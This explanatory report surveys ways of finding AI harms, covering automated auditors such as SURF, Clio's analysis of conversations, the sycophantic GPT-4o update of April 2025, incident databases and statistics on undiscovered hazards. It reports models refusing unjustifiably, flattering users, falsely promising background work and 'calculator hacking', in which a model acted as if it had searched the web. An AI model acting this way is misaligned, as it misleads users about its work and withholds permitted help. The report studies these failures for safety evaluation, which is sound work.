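Software can try far more prompts than people can. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool for finding cases where a model applies a normal behaviour in the wrong situation. A researcher first writes a rubric describing the failure, such as "contradicts a user who is right". SURF also needs a long list of prompt attributes, such as "is in Russian" or "asks for a yes or no".

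In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. SURF saves the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight:

w(a) = sum of the scores of all saved prompts with attribute a

If "asks for a yes or no" appears in two saved prompts with scores of 90 and 70, its weight is 160. If "is about cars" appears in one with a score of 40, its weight is 40, so the next round draws the first attribute four times as often. Typically, about 15 searches run in parallel for up to 20 rounds each, so that they do not all converge on similar prompts.

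Murray and colleagues found odd failures in models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle. In the search for unjustified refusals, all 75 final results violated the rubric for four of the seven models, compared with only 1% for Opus 4.5. These percentages do not estimate how often users encounter the problem, because SURF keeps only the worst cases it finds.

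To test whether the failures were flukes, the researchers reworded the best prompts from each search 20 times and ran every version 100 times. In most searches, the failure still occurred in tens of per cent of the answers. They also traced several failures in an open model, Tülu 3, to patterns in its training data, which gives developers something to fix.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

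*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) presents a method for finding failures without describing them in advance. The method gives the same prompts to a model before and after developers change it. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two versions differ. A second model then uses the hypothesis to guess which version wrote which new answers. The hypothesis passes if the guesses are more accurate than chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

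The researchers tried three changes with three collections of prompts. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed, with the number tested in brackets.

| Change | Personality and values (135) | Possible stereotypes (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

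After one of the edits, which changed a fact about the capital of Albania, the model unexpectedly began to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other things. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

The last row shows how much the results depend on the prompts. If the researchers had used only questions about personality and values, they would have found no side effects from removing Harry Potter. The prompts about possible stereotypes showed that the model had become slightly worse at completing factual statements about people and other subjects. Pope and colleagues also warn that their method looks at typical answers and may miss rare failures. Because the method looks for differences between two versions, it also cannot detect a fault they share, such as a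 chatbot giving dangerous doses both before and after an update.

### Can a search find a failure nobody described?

SURF can find unexpected forms of a failure that someone has described. A rubric about ignoring a user's distress would cover the case of the locked-in child, even if its author never imagined that a model would mistake an emergency for a riddle. SURF can also reveal triggers that nobody suspected, such as financial vocabulary in a harmless request for code.

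SURF can miss harms that its rubric doesn't describe. If the rubric is "recommends a wrong dose", a response that gives the correct dose but omits the usual advice to ask a pharmacist scores close to zero, and SURF discards it. A researcher could write a broader rubric, such as "does anything a sensible user would object to", but the judge would then have to recognise the harm without a description of it. The judge may overlook the same things as the people whose writing it learned from.

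Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, has a similar limit. Researchers write a starting scenario, a language model acts it out with the system under test over several turns, and another model scores the transcript. Murray and colleagues argue that auditing agents that start from such scenarios may explore less broadly than SURF. They built SURF, but their point is reasonable, since a scenario about blackmail is unlikely to reveal much about medicine. However, Petri can hold a long conversation, whereas SURF tests one prompt at a time, so it could not detect that a chatbot's warnings fade after an hour.

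Pope and colleagues' method comes closest to finding a failure nobody has described in advance, but it only finds differences between versions. People still have to choose the prompts and decide whether the new version's behaviour could hurt anyone.

People and software are therefore more useful together. Once a tester has noticed the fading warning, a researcher can write a rubric for it and use an automated auditor to measure how common it is. OpenAI already does something similar, using red teamers' prompts as seeds for larger automated evaluations. It would also be worth having people read a random sample of the answers that an automated search discarded, since a harm missing from the rubric would most likely be among them.

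## Finding harms in deployment data and user reports

Red teamers stop testing when a campaign ends, but people keep using a chatbot for as long as it is available, and they ask things nobody at the company thought of. Errors too rare to appear in tests can therefore show up once the product has millions of users.

Other harms take longer to develop than any test session lasts. In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but a 50-minute red-teaming task would not have revealed the pattern. The researchers suggested prompting people to take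 a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff thought the study was too small and that the idea made no progress for months.

### How Clio works

A company can search its users' conversations for harm, but its staff cannot read millions of them, and users may not want them to. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, therefore built a system in which language models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

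1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its language and topic, and leaves out private details. One topic might be "asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler".
2. Software turns each topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar topics. Questions about children's doses would end up together even if parents worded them differently.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
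4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. Another model removes any summary that still contains some.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map. They can colour the map by, for example, how often Claude refused to answer.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations, it recovered the correct topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of its output from 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups.

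The third step protects privacy but can hide a serious failure. If the AI recommended a dangerous dose to only five parents, Clio would discard their group or merge it into a larger one with a harmless title. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuitable for finding a single extreme case. Clio also analyses only conversations, so it cannot show whether a child fell ill.

### What Clio and its successors found

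In a million conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and app development, at just over 10%. Smaller categories included dream interpretation and running Dungeons & Dragons games.

Clio revealed many accounts that were asking for search engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety filters, which flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

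Anthropic used Clio to look for unforeseen problems after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. Every abuse that Tamkin and colleagues describe broke a rule Anthropic already had, so their examples are good evidence that Clio can find hidden cases of known problems, but weaker evidence that it can find new kinds of harm.

In 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study people's work and their conversations about emotional support. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) then used it to search 1.5 million conversations for a less obvious harm, in which a chatbot distorts what users believe, value or do. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when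 to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges. Some people who sent such messages later said "it wasn't me" and regretted sending them.

Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to the average conversation, so people harmed in this way are unlikely to complain, at least at the time.

OpenAI uses a different method, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026). Models searched for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then judged whether ChatGPT was at fault. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows of data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising for hours to finish work in the background, which it could not do.

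A search that starts from unhappy users has an advantage over tools such as SURF, which need a rubric, because nobody has to describe the failures in advance. But it would tend to miss the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues, since flattery may improve a user's mood.

### What outsiders can see

Only the company that runs a chatbot holds its full logs. Outside researchers can use what the company publishes, such as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which gives aggregate data on how often people use ChatGPT and what they use it for. They can also use public collections of conversations, but these contain too much casual use to be representative.

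Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies in spring 2026. The teams came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations and used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The Stanford team found that over half of its conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves.

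The teams could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, but they saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number of conversations in each, so they could not check the descriptions against the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company edited or removed about 2 to 3% of the groups because they described how users got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against imitators, but it withholds the material that researchers studying those safeguards would most want. The three studies also excluded business customers, so a clinic's dosing assistant would not have appeared in any of them.

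The wording of a question can also lead to reports of harms that are not there. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will report a fault, however trivial, in every one. Anthropic advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer. It removed one question's results from the Oxford data because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

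### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. One change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and the investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe what the company knew before the launch.

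| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process, although staff had discussed the risk |

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to praise users and prolong conversations, and opened an internal channel to discuss it. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures over the team's impressions, and completed the release on Friday 25 April.

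Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people tend to like agreement. The company added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned early trials with volunteers and said it would announce even small updates.

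Within a weekend, users reported flattery that the formal tests had missed. But only users who recognised the flattery and disliked it complained. A month earlier, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These people were describing a possible harm as a benefit. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

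The rollback did not solve the problem either, because Altman acknowledged that the restored version was also too sycophantic. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries later looked for such cases and found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Journalists cannot establish from these cases how often the chatbot was to blame.

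### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI published its first estimates that October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
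| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added up. The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since many people in any large population are unwell. To judge whether it did, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same users over time.

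Small error rates can greatly distort counts of rare events. Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) are in a crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. A company that simply counted the flags would report 0.16%, more than twice the true share. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

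The same publication reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers in these conversations by 65 to 80%. OpenAI defined a satisfactory answer with advice from clinicians, and the clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Later announcements give more detail about safeguards than about how many people need them. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described tests that simulate long conversations and a planned feature that alerts a person chosen by the user, but gave no new estimates of distress. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public benchmark built with more than 80 mental health experts and put ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion. If the 2025 shares still held, about 700,000 people a week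 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Other companies may define distress differently, which would make their figures hard to compare with OpenAI's. In a study summarised by epocrates in 2026, McBain and colleagues propose that researchers and companies report separately on crises, requests for clinical help and ordinary emotional conversations.

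### Incident databases and duties to report

People outside the companies rely mostly on incident databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and had reached entry number 1,697 by September 2026. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically collects events from the news. MIT's tracker uses a language model to rate the incidents in the AI Incident Database and adds none of its own.

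The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels of severity. Ten are based on CSET's framework and include physical harm, property damage, financial loss and human rights violations. The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model that classifies incidents agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. One incident can count under several types, and the lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Adding up every entry would therefore greatly exaggerate the amount of harm.

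The date an entry was added can also mislead. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added two cases of American police officers who had used a licence-plate reading system to track women. One of the officers had been arrested in 2022. A chart of entries by date added would show a sudden rise in such cases, but an editor may simply have read about one and searched for others.

Legal reporting duties could fill some gaps, because companies know of events that never reach the news. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Signatories of the Code of Practice have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities once the rules for those systems apply.

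California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries caused by a model that its developer no longer controls. If a child died because a chatbot gave the wrong dose for a medicine, the provider might have to report it in the EU but not in California. Even in the EU, the deadline starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, and the parents may tell a doctor who doesn't inform the company.

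Outsiders can report some problems directly. California's emergency office has to accept reports from the public, and several AI companies pay researchers who find security flaws. The companies rarely pay for reports of other faults, such as bad medical advice. A researcher who finds the same fault in several companies' models may also have to report it to each company separately. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a centre that would pass each report to every company affected.

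### Borrowing a method from drug safety

Medicines regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, manufacturers and patients. Most cases go unreported, and nobody knows exactly how many people took each drug. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that such data therefore cannot give the true rate of a side effect. Regulators can still check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

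The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) measures this. For chatbots, it would be

PRR = (share of complaints about one chatbot that concern a given problem) / (share of complaints about all other chatbots that concern it)

Suppose a consumer agency receives 10,000 complaints.

| | Wrong medicine doses | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

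Wrong doses account for 3% of the complaints about chatbot A and 1% of those about the others, so the ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 4.5. This counts as a signal by the threshold in *Investigating the Detection of Adverse Drug Events in a UK General Practice* (2013) because the whole interval is above 1. If every complaint count were a tenth as large, the ratio would still be 3, but the interval would be 0.8 to 10.9 and there would be no signal.

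A signal is a reason to investigate, because Chatbot A may give worse dosing advice or may just be popular with parents. But the agency can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use the chatbot, and the ratio stays the same if its users complain twice as often about everything.

Publicity can distort the ratio. If a television programme about chatbot A prompted 60 more people to report old dosing errors, the ratio would rise to 8.5 although the chatbot had not changed. A bad fault in a rival product can lower the ratio, a weakness noted in *Retrofitting Vector Representations of Adverse Event Reporting Data to Structured Knowledge* (2020). If another chatbot's failure added 300 dosing complaints to the second row, chatbot A's ratio would fall to 0.7, hiding its own dosing problem.

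No published study seems to have applied the ratio to AI, although a company could use it privately. Public incident databases are a poor place to start, because they either hold fewer than 2,000 incidents or depend on what journalists cover. The complaints a company receives would be more suitable. For example, OpenAI could have compared the share of complaints that mentioned flattery for two versions of GPT-4o. That might have measured the April problem faster, but it would not have helped the people who enjoyed being flattered.

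### The privacy cost of looking

People confide in chatbots, so searching their conversations for harm involves reading things they may have told nobody else. Even when software does most of the reading, people at the companies see some of the conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

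Summaries reduce the exposure of private information but may still leak some of it. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from systems like Clio. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack the data from its 2026 studies. In two weeks they could not identify any user, though they linked one group to a particular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group, which will make the data safer but rare harms harder to find.

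When Anthropic looks for abuse, it already switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A company that wanted to warn parents about a dangerous dose would need the same access, because it cannot contact people whose identities it has removed.

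## Unknown unknowns and estimates of what has not been found

Surveys, tests and user reports produce lists of AI hazards, but nobody can tell from a list alone how many hazards are missing from it. People often call the missing hazards "unknown unknowns". Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the phrase famous at a news briefing in 2002, but Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) report that engineers already used the idea in the 1950s. The phrase covers several situations with different remedies. Under some conditions, statisticians can estimate how many hazards a search has missed without knowing what those hazards are.

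### Unknown to whom?

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) divides extreme and surprising events into three types, according to who knew about them.

| Type | Invented example | What could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows of it | Talking to chatbots delays small children's speech in a way no one has suspected | Open-ended testing, deployment data, studies that follow users for years |
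| Somebody knows, but not the assessor | Poison centres know that parents confuse two strengths of a medicine, and the chatbot's developer doesn't | Repositories, incident databases, expert panels, consultation |
| The assessor knows, but dismissed it as negligible | The developer decides that unit errors are too rare to matter | Larger tests, better estimates, an outside review of the decision |

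The second type is the easiest to reduce because somebody has already done the research. A developer who consults several frameworks instead of one will find more of these hazards.

Risks of the third type can stay dismissed for decades if the evidence for dismissing them is poor. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven contributed, gives the example of natural gas. Until about 1960, engineers believed it could not explode in the open air, and experiments seemed to confirm this. But those experiments had used too little gas, and later trials with larger clouds produced explosions.

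Dismissal can also be deliberate. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes organisations that find a software flaw, record its severity and release the product anyway. It recommends that, before each release, developers compare the number of flaws fixed with the number identified. A developer who has identified 120 flaws and fixed 90 has a ratio of 75% and is about to release a product with 30 known flaws. More searching will not help with those 30, because they have already been found and somebody has to reconsider the decision to release the product without fixing them.

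Known hazards can also combine unexpectedly. As the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association points out, a blowout was an obvious risk for the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was destroyed in 2010. The surprise was that workers misread pressure tests and missed warning data, and then two safety systems failed. A register that lists each hazard separately can include all of these and still omit the combination that caused the disaster.

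### Can a search find what nobody has imagined?

A sceptic might argue that no method can find a hazard no one has imagined, because people have to describe a hazard before they can search for it, and they can't describe one they haven't imagined.

The second premise is true almost by definition, though it applies only to Aven's first type. The first premise is false, because people often notice things they were not looking for. OpenAI's red teamers did not need a category for unprompted voice imitation to notice GPT-4o doing it.

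Software can sometimes do the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next answer. An automated audit then looked for misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the audit found "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had released the model without knowing about this. The result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

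A weaker version of the sceptic's argument still holds, because a hazard can be found only if it shows up in something that a person or program examines and the examiner recognises the problem. Old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a new model's new abilities. A simulation of one million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

No search can be shown to be complete, even one that finds thousands of security flaws. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses Rice's theorem to conclude that the supply of undiscovered flaws is, for practical purposes, unlimited. Under this theorem from computing theory, no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do.

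### The chance that the next report is new

Suppose a company has sorted its user reports by kind of hazard and wants to know how likely the next report is to reveal a new kind. It can take one report out of the pile at random and pretend that it has just arrived. The report would be new only if no other report in the pile describes the same kind. If there are n reports, and s kinds have exactly one report each, this is true of s reports out of n. The estimate is therefore

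chance that the next report shows a new kind ≈ s / n

The algebra gives the same answer. If a report has probability pᵢ of describing kind i, the average value of s/n is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the chance that a report describes some kind (pᵢ) that was absent from the previous n − 1 reports. The company has n reports, one more than in the formula, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

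With 400 reports and 12 kinds that appear once, the estimated chance that the next report describes a new kind is 12/400, or 3%. The company can expect to read about 33 more reports before it finds a new kind. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

The 3% is a share of future reports, and the number of undiscovered kinds is a separate question. Suppose that d kinds appear exactly twice. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao puts the number of unseen kinds at no less than about

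s² / 2d

If d is 6, the formula gives 144/12, or at least 12 more kinds. This is only a minimum because the missing 3% could be a dozen uncommon hazards or thousands of extremely rare ones.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both formulas to fuzzing, in which software bombards a program with generated inputs to make it fail. In one week-long run on an image-processing library, the fuzzer found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths through the program. But the estimate excludes any paths that fuzzer could not reach. User reports have the same limitation, since even a large collection will contain little about flattery that users enjoy.

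### Two red teams and their overlap

A company without many reports can estimate what it has missed by comparing two independent searches. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that it has long been used to estimate how many defects software inspectors have missed.

Suppose one red team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the hazards, its 15 findings imply a total of 50:

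total ≈ (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29, so about 21 remain unfound. The Chapman estimate, a common correction for small samples, gives a total of 47, which leaves 18 unfound.

Small changes in the overlap change the estimate substantially. With five shared hazards instead of six, the first formula gives a total of 60, of which 30 are unfound. With eight, it gives about 38, of which 10 or 11 are unfound. False alarms also affect the estimate. If three of the second team's unshared findings turned out not to be hazards, the estimated total would fall from 50 to 40.

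The teams also have to work independently. If both use the same taxonomy, they will tend to find the same hazards, and the company will underestimate how many are left. It will also underestimate if some hazards are easier to find than others. If the teams divide the subject between them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes an extreme case, in which one program listed citations made by label and another listed citations made by name. Authors normally use one or the other, so the two lists would overlap little even if both were complete.

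*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions another way to measure how well testers search: plant flaws and count how many they find. If testers find four of ten planted flaws, they probably miss more than half of similar real ones. But someone had to think of the planted flaws, so the result may overestimate how many stranger flaws testers would find.

### Testing the 3% estimate

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose that companies use s/n to decide when software is ready for release. They tested the idea in a simulation with 20 equally common bugs, where they knew the right answer.

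| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance of a new bug | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The averages are close, and the estimate errs on the safe side, as the algebra predicts. But a company has only one sample, and with 25 reports, nearly half of the samples gave an estimate below the truth, so "upper bound" is a misleading name for a single result. In the example with 400 reports, where 12 kinds appeared once and six appeared twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 5.4%, so a cautious company would plan for 5%.

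Estimates from very small samples are even less reliable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which 15 answers from a language model fall into six groups, three of which contain only one answer. These three single answers give an estimate of 3/15, or 20%, close to the true figure of 21%. One more single answer in place of a repeat would have raised the estimate to 27%. They propose a correction that pulls such unstable estimates towards 50%, the value that expresses the least confidence either way.

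The reports also have to record independent encounters with a hazard. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public bug archives, where people usually file a bug once however many users it affects. The same problem rules out any list with duplicates removed, such as the catalogue Rao and colleagues compiled from model cards. Publicity causes the opposite error. If a news story prompts 100 more people to report a problem the company already knows about, the estimate drops from 3% (12/400) to 2.4% (12/500), although nobody has looked for anything new.

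The estimate also holds only if the users and the model stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Fixing a fault can also expose others. If a chatbot wrongly refuses every question about children's medicine, users will report the refusals but never see a wrong dose. Once the developer removes the refusals, users will see wrong doses that the earlier estimate did not include. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their method automatically covers faults hidden by other faults, but this is true only until somebody fixes the faults that hide them.

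### How the categories change the answer

The Good–Turing estimate depends on what counts as a kind of hazard. The table sorts the same 400 reports in three ways.

| Sorting | Kinds with one report | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original categories | 12 | 3% |
| "Wrong dose", with 28 reports, split into 28 medicines | 40 | 10% |
| Everything merged into the MIT repository's seven domains | 0 | 0% |

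All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and the last is nearly useless because almost any future report would fit one of seven broad domains. A company that wanted a reassuring figure could get one by choosing broad categories, so it should fix the categories before it counts and make them about as specific as the tests and safeguards it would introduce in response. Capture–recapture has the same weakness, because someone must decide whether two teams' findings are the same hazard.

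Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect in real data. They measured the share of cases that belong to situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples, using data from wearable sensors that recognise the wearer's activity. One dataset contained 14 situations when they divided it by activity alone, 44 when they added the angle of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. The share rose each time, although the data had not changed.

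With a threshold of five examples and an even finer division, about 95% of cases in another sensor dataset were thinly supported, as were about 95% of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues call such situations "effectively 'unseen'", which is an overstatement, because a diagnosis with four examples has been seen, though rarely. The 95% figures also exclude situations that never occurred in the sample, because they were calculated from observed frequencies. The match between the two datasets depends on how finely the sensor data was divided, since a coarser division would have given a lower figure.

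The results are still useful to anyone testing a medical chatbot. A developer might have thousands of test questions about fever and only two about fever in a premature baby with kidney disease. A good average score would be little evidence that the chatbot handles the second case well. But the study did not measure hazards, so it is not evidence that 95% of AI hazards are undiscovered.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test

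Some hazards of Aven's third type look negligible only because the tests are small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict how a model will behave when it answers far more questions than its developer can test.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that a question produces a dangerous answer, for example by asking it many times, whereas an ordinary test records whether one answer to each question was dangerous. They use the ten riskiest questions to fit a line showing how the highest p grows with the number of questions. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the logarithm of the highest p towards zero by a constant factor.

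Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest of 100 questions produces a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 answers. The natural logarithm of this probability has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, from −9.2 to −6.9. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will produce a dangerous dose in about 0.6% of answers, and the riskiest of a million in about 5%.

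The forecasts were fairly accurate for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single question is especially dangerous. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

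The method can't find an unknown hazard, because researchers must first name the behaviour. Jones and colleagues also assume that future questions resemble the test questions, which is doubtful if attackers learn from their failures. They checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a forecast for a popular chatbot may need to cover millions of times more questions than the test did.

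Newer methods reach further. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tests estimates for events as rare as one in a billion.

Deployment simulation can also forecast frequencies, but it works poorly for very rare events, and its forecasts can be far off even for more common ones. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

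### Why a small estimate doesn't rule out catastrophe

The Good–Turing estimate does not account for severity, so a misspelt greeting counts as much as a fatal dose. Suppose one report in a million would describe a catastrophe. A sample of 400 reports would have a 99.96% chance of containing no such report, and the missing hazard would add only 0.0001 percentage points to the true chance that the next report describes a new hazard. The company's estimate would be about 3% whether or not the catastrophic hazard existed.

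Weighting each hazard by its severity works for situations that people have identified but rarely observed, such as a fall recorded by a wearable sensor. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest this weighting as future work, and Pal and colleagues include a weighted version of their measure. The method doesn't work for hazards that nobody has identified, because nobody can choose weights for them.

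The estimates are more useful for comparing searches than for declaring a product safe. If one team finds a new kind of hazard every 30 reports and another finds one every 300, the company should probably give the first team more time. A high estimate is also a good reason to delay a release, but a low one supports only the claim that more searching of the same kind, among the same users, would rarely find anything new.

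### Protection without a name for the hazard

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association argues that unthinkable events can be managed. It recommends learning more, so that fewer events remain unthinkable, and building systems that can absorb surprises. Spring similarly argues that if the number of security flaws is effectively unlimited, spending money on distributing fixes quickly and making systems resilient does more good than trying to find them all.

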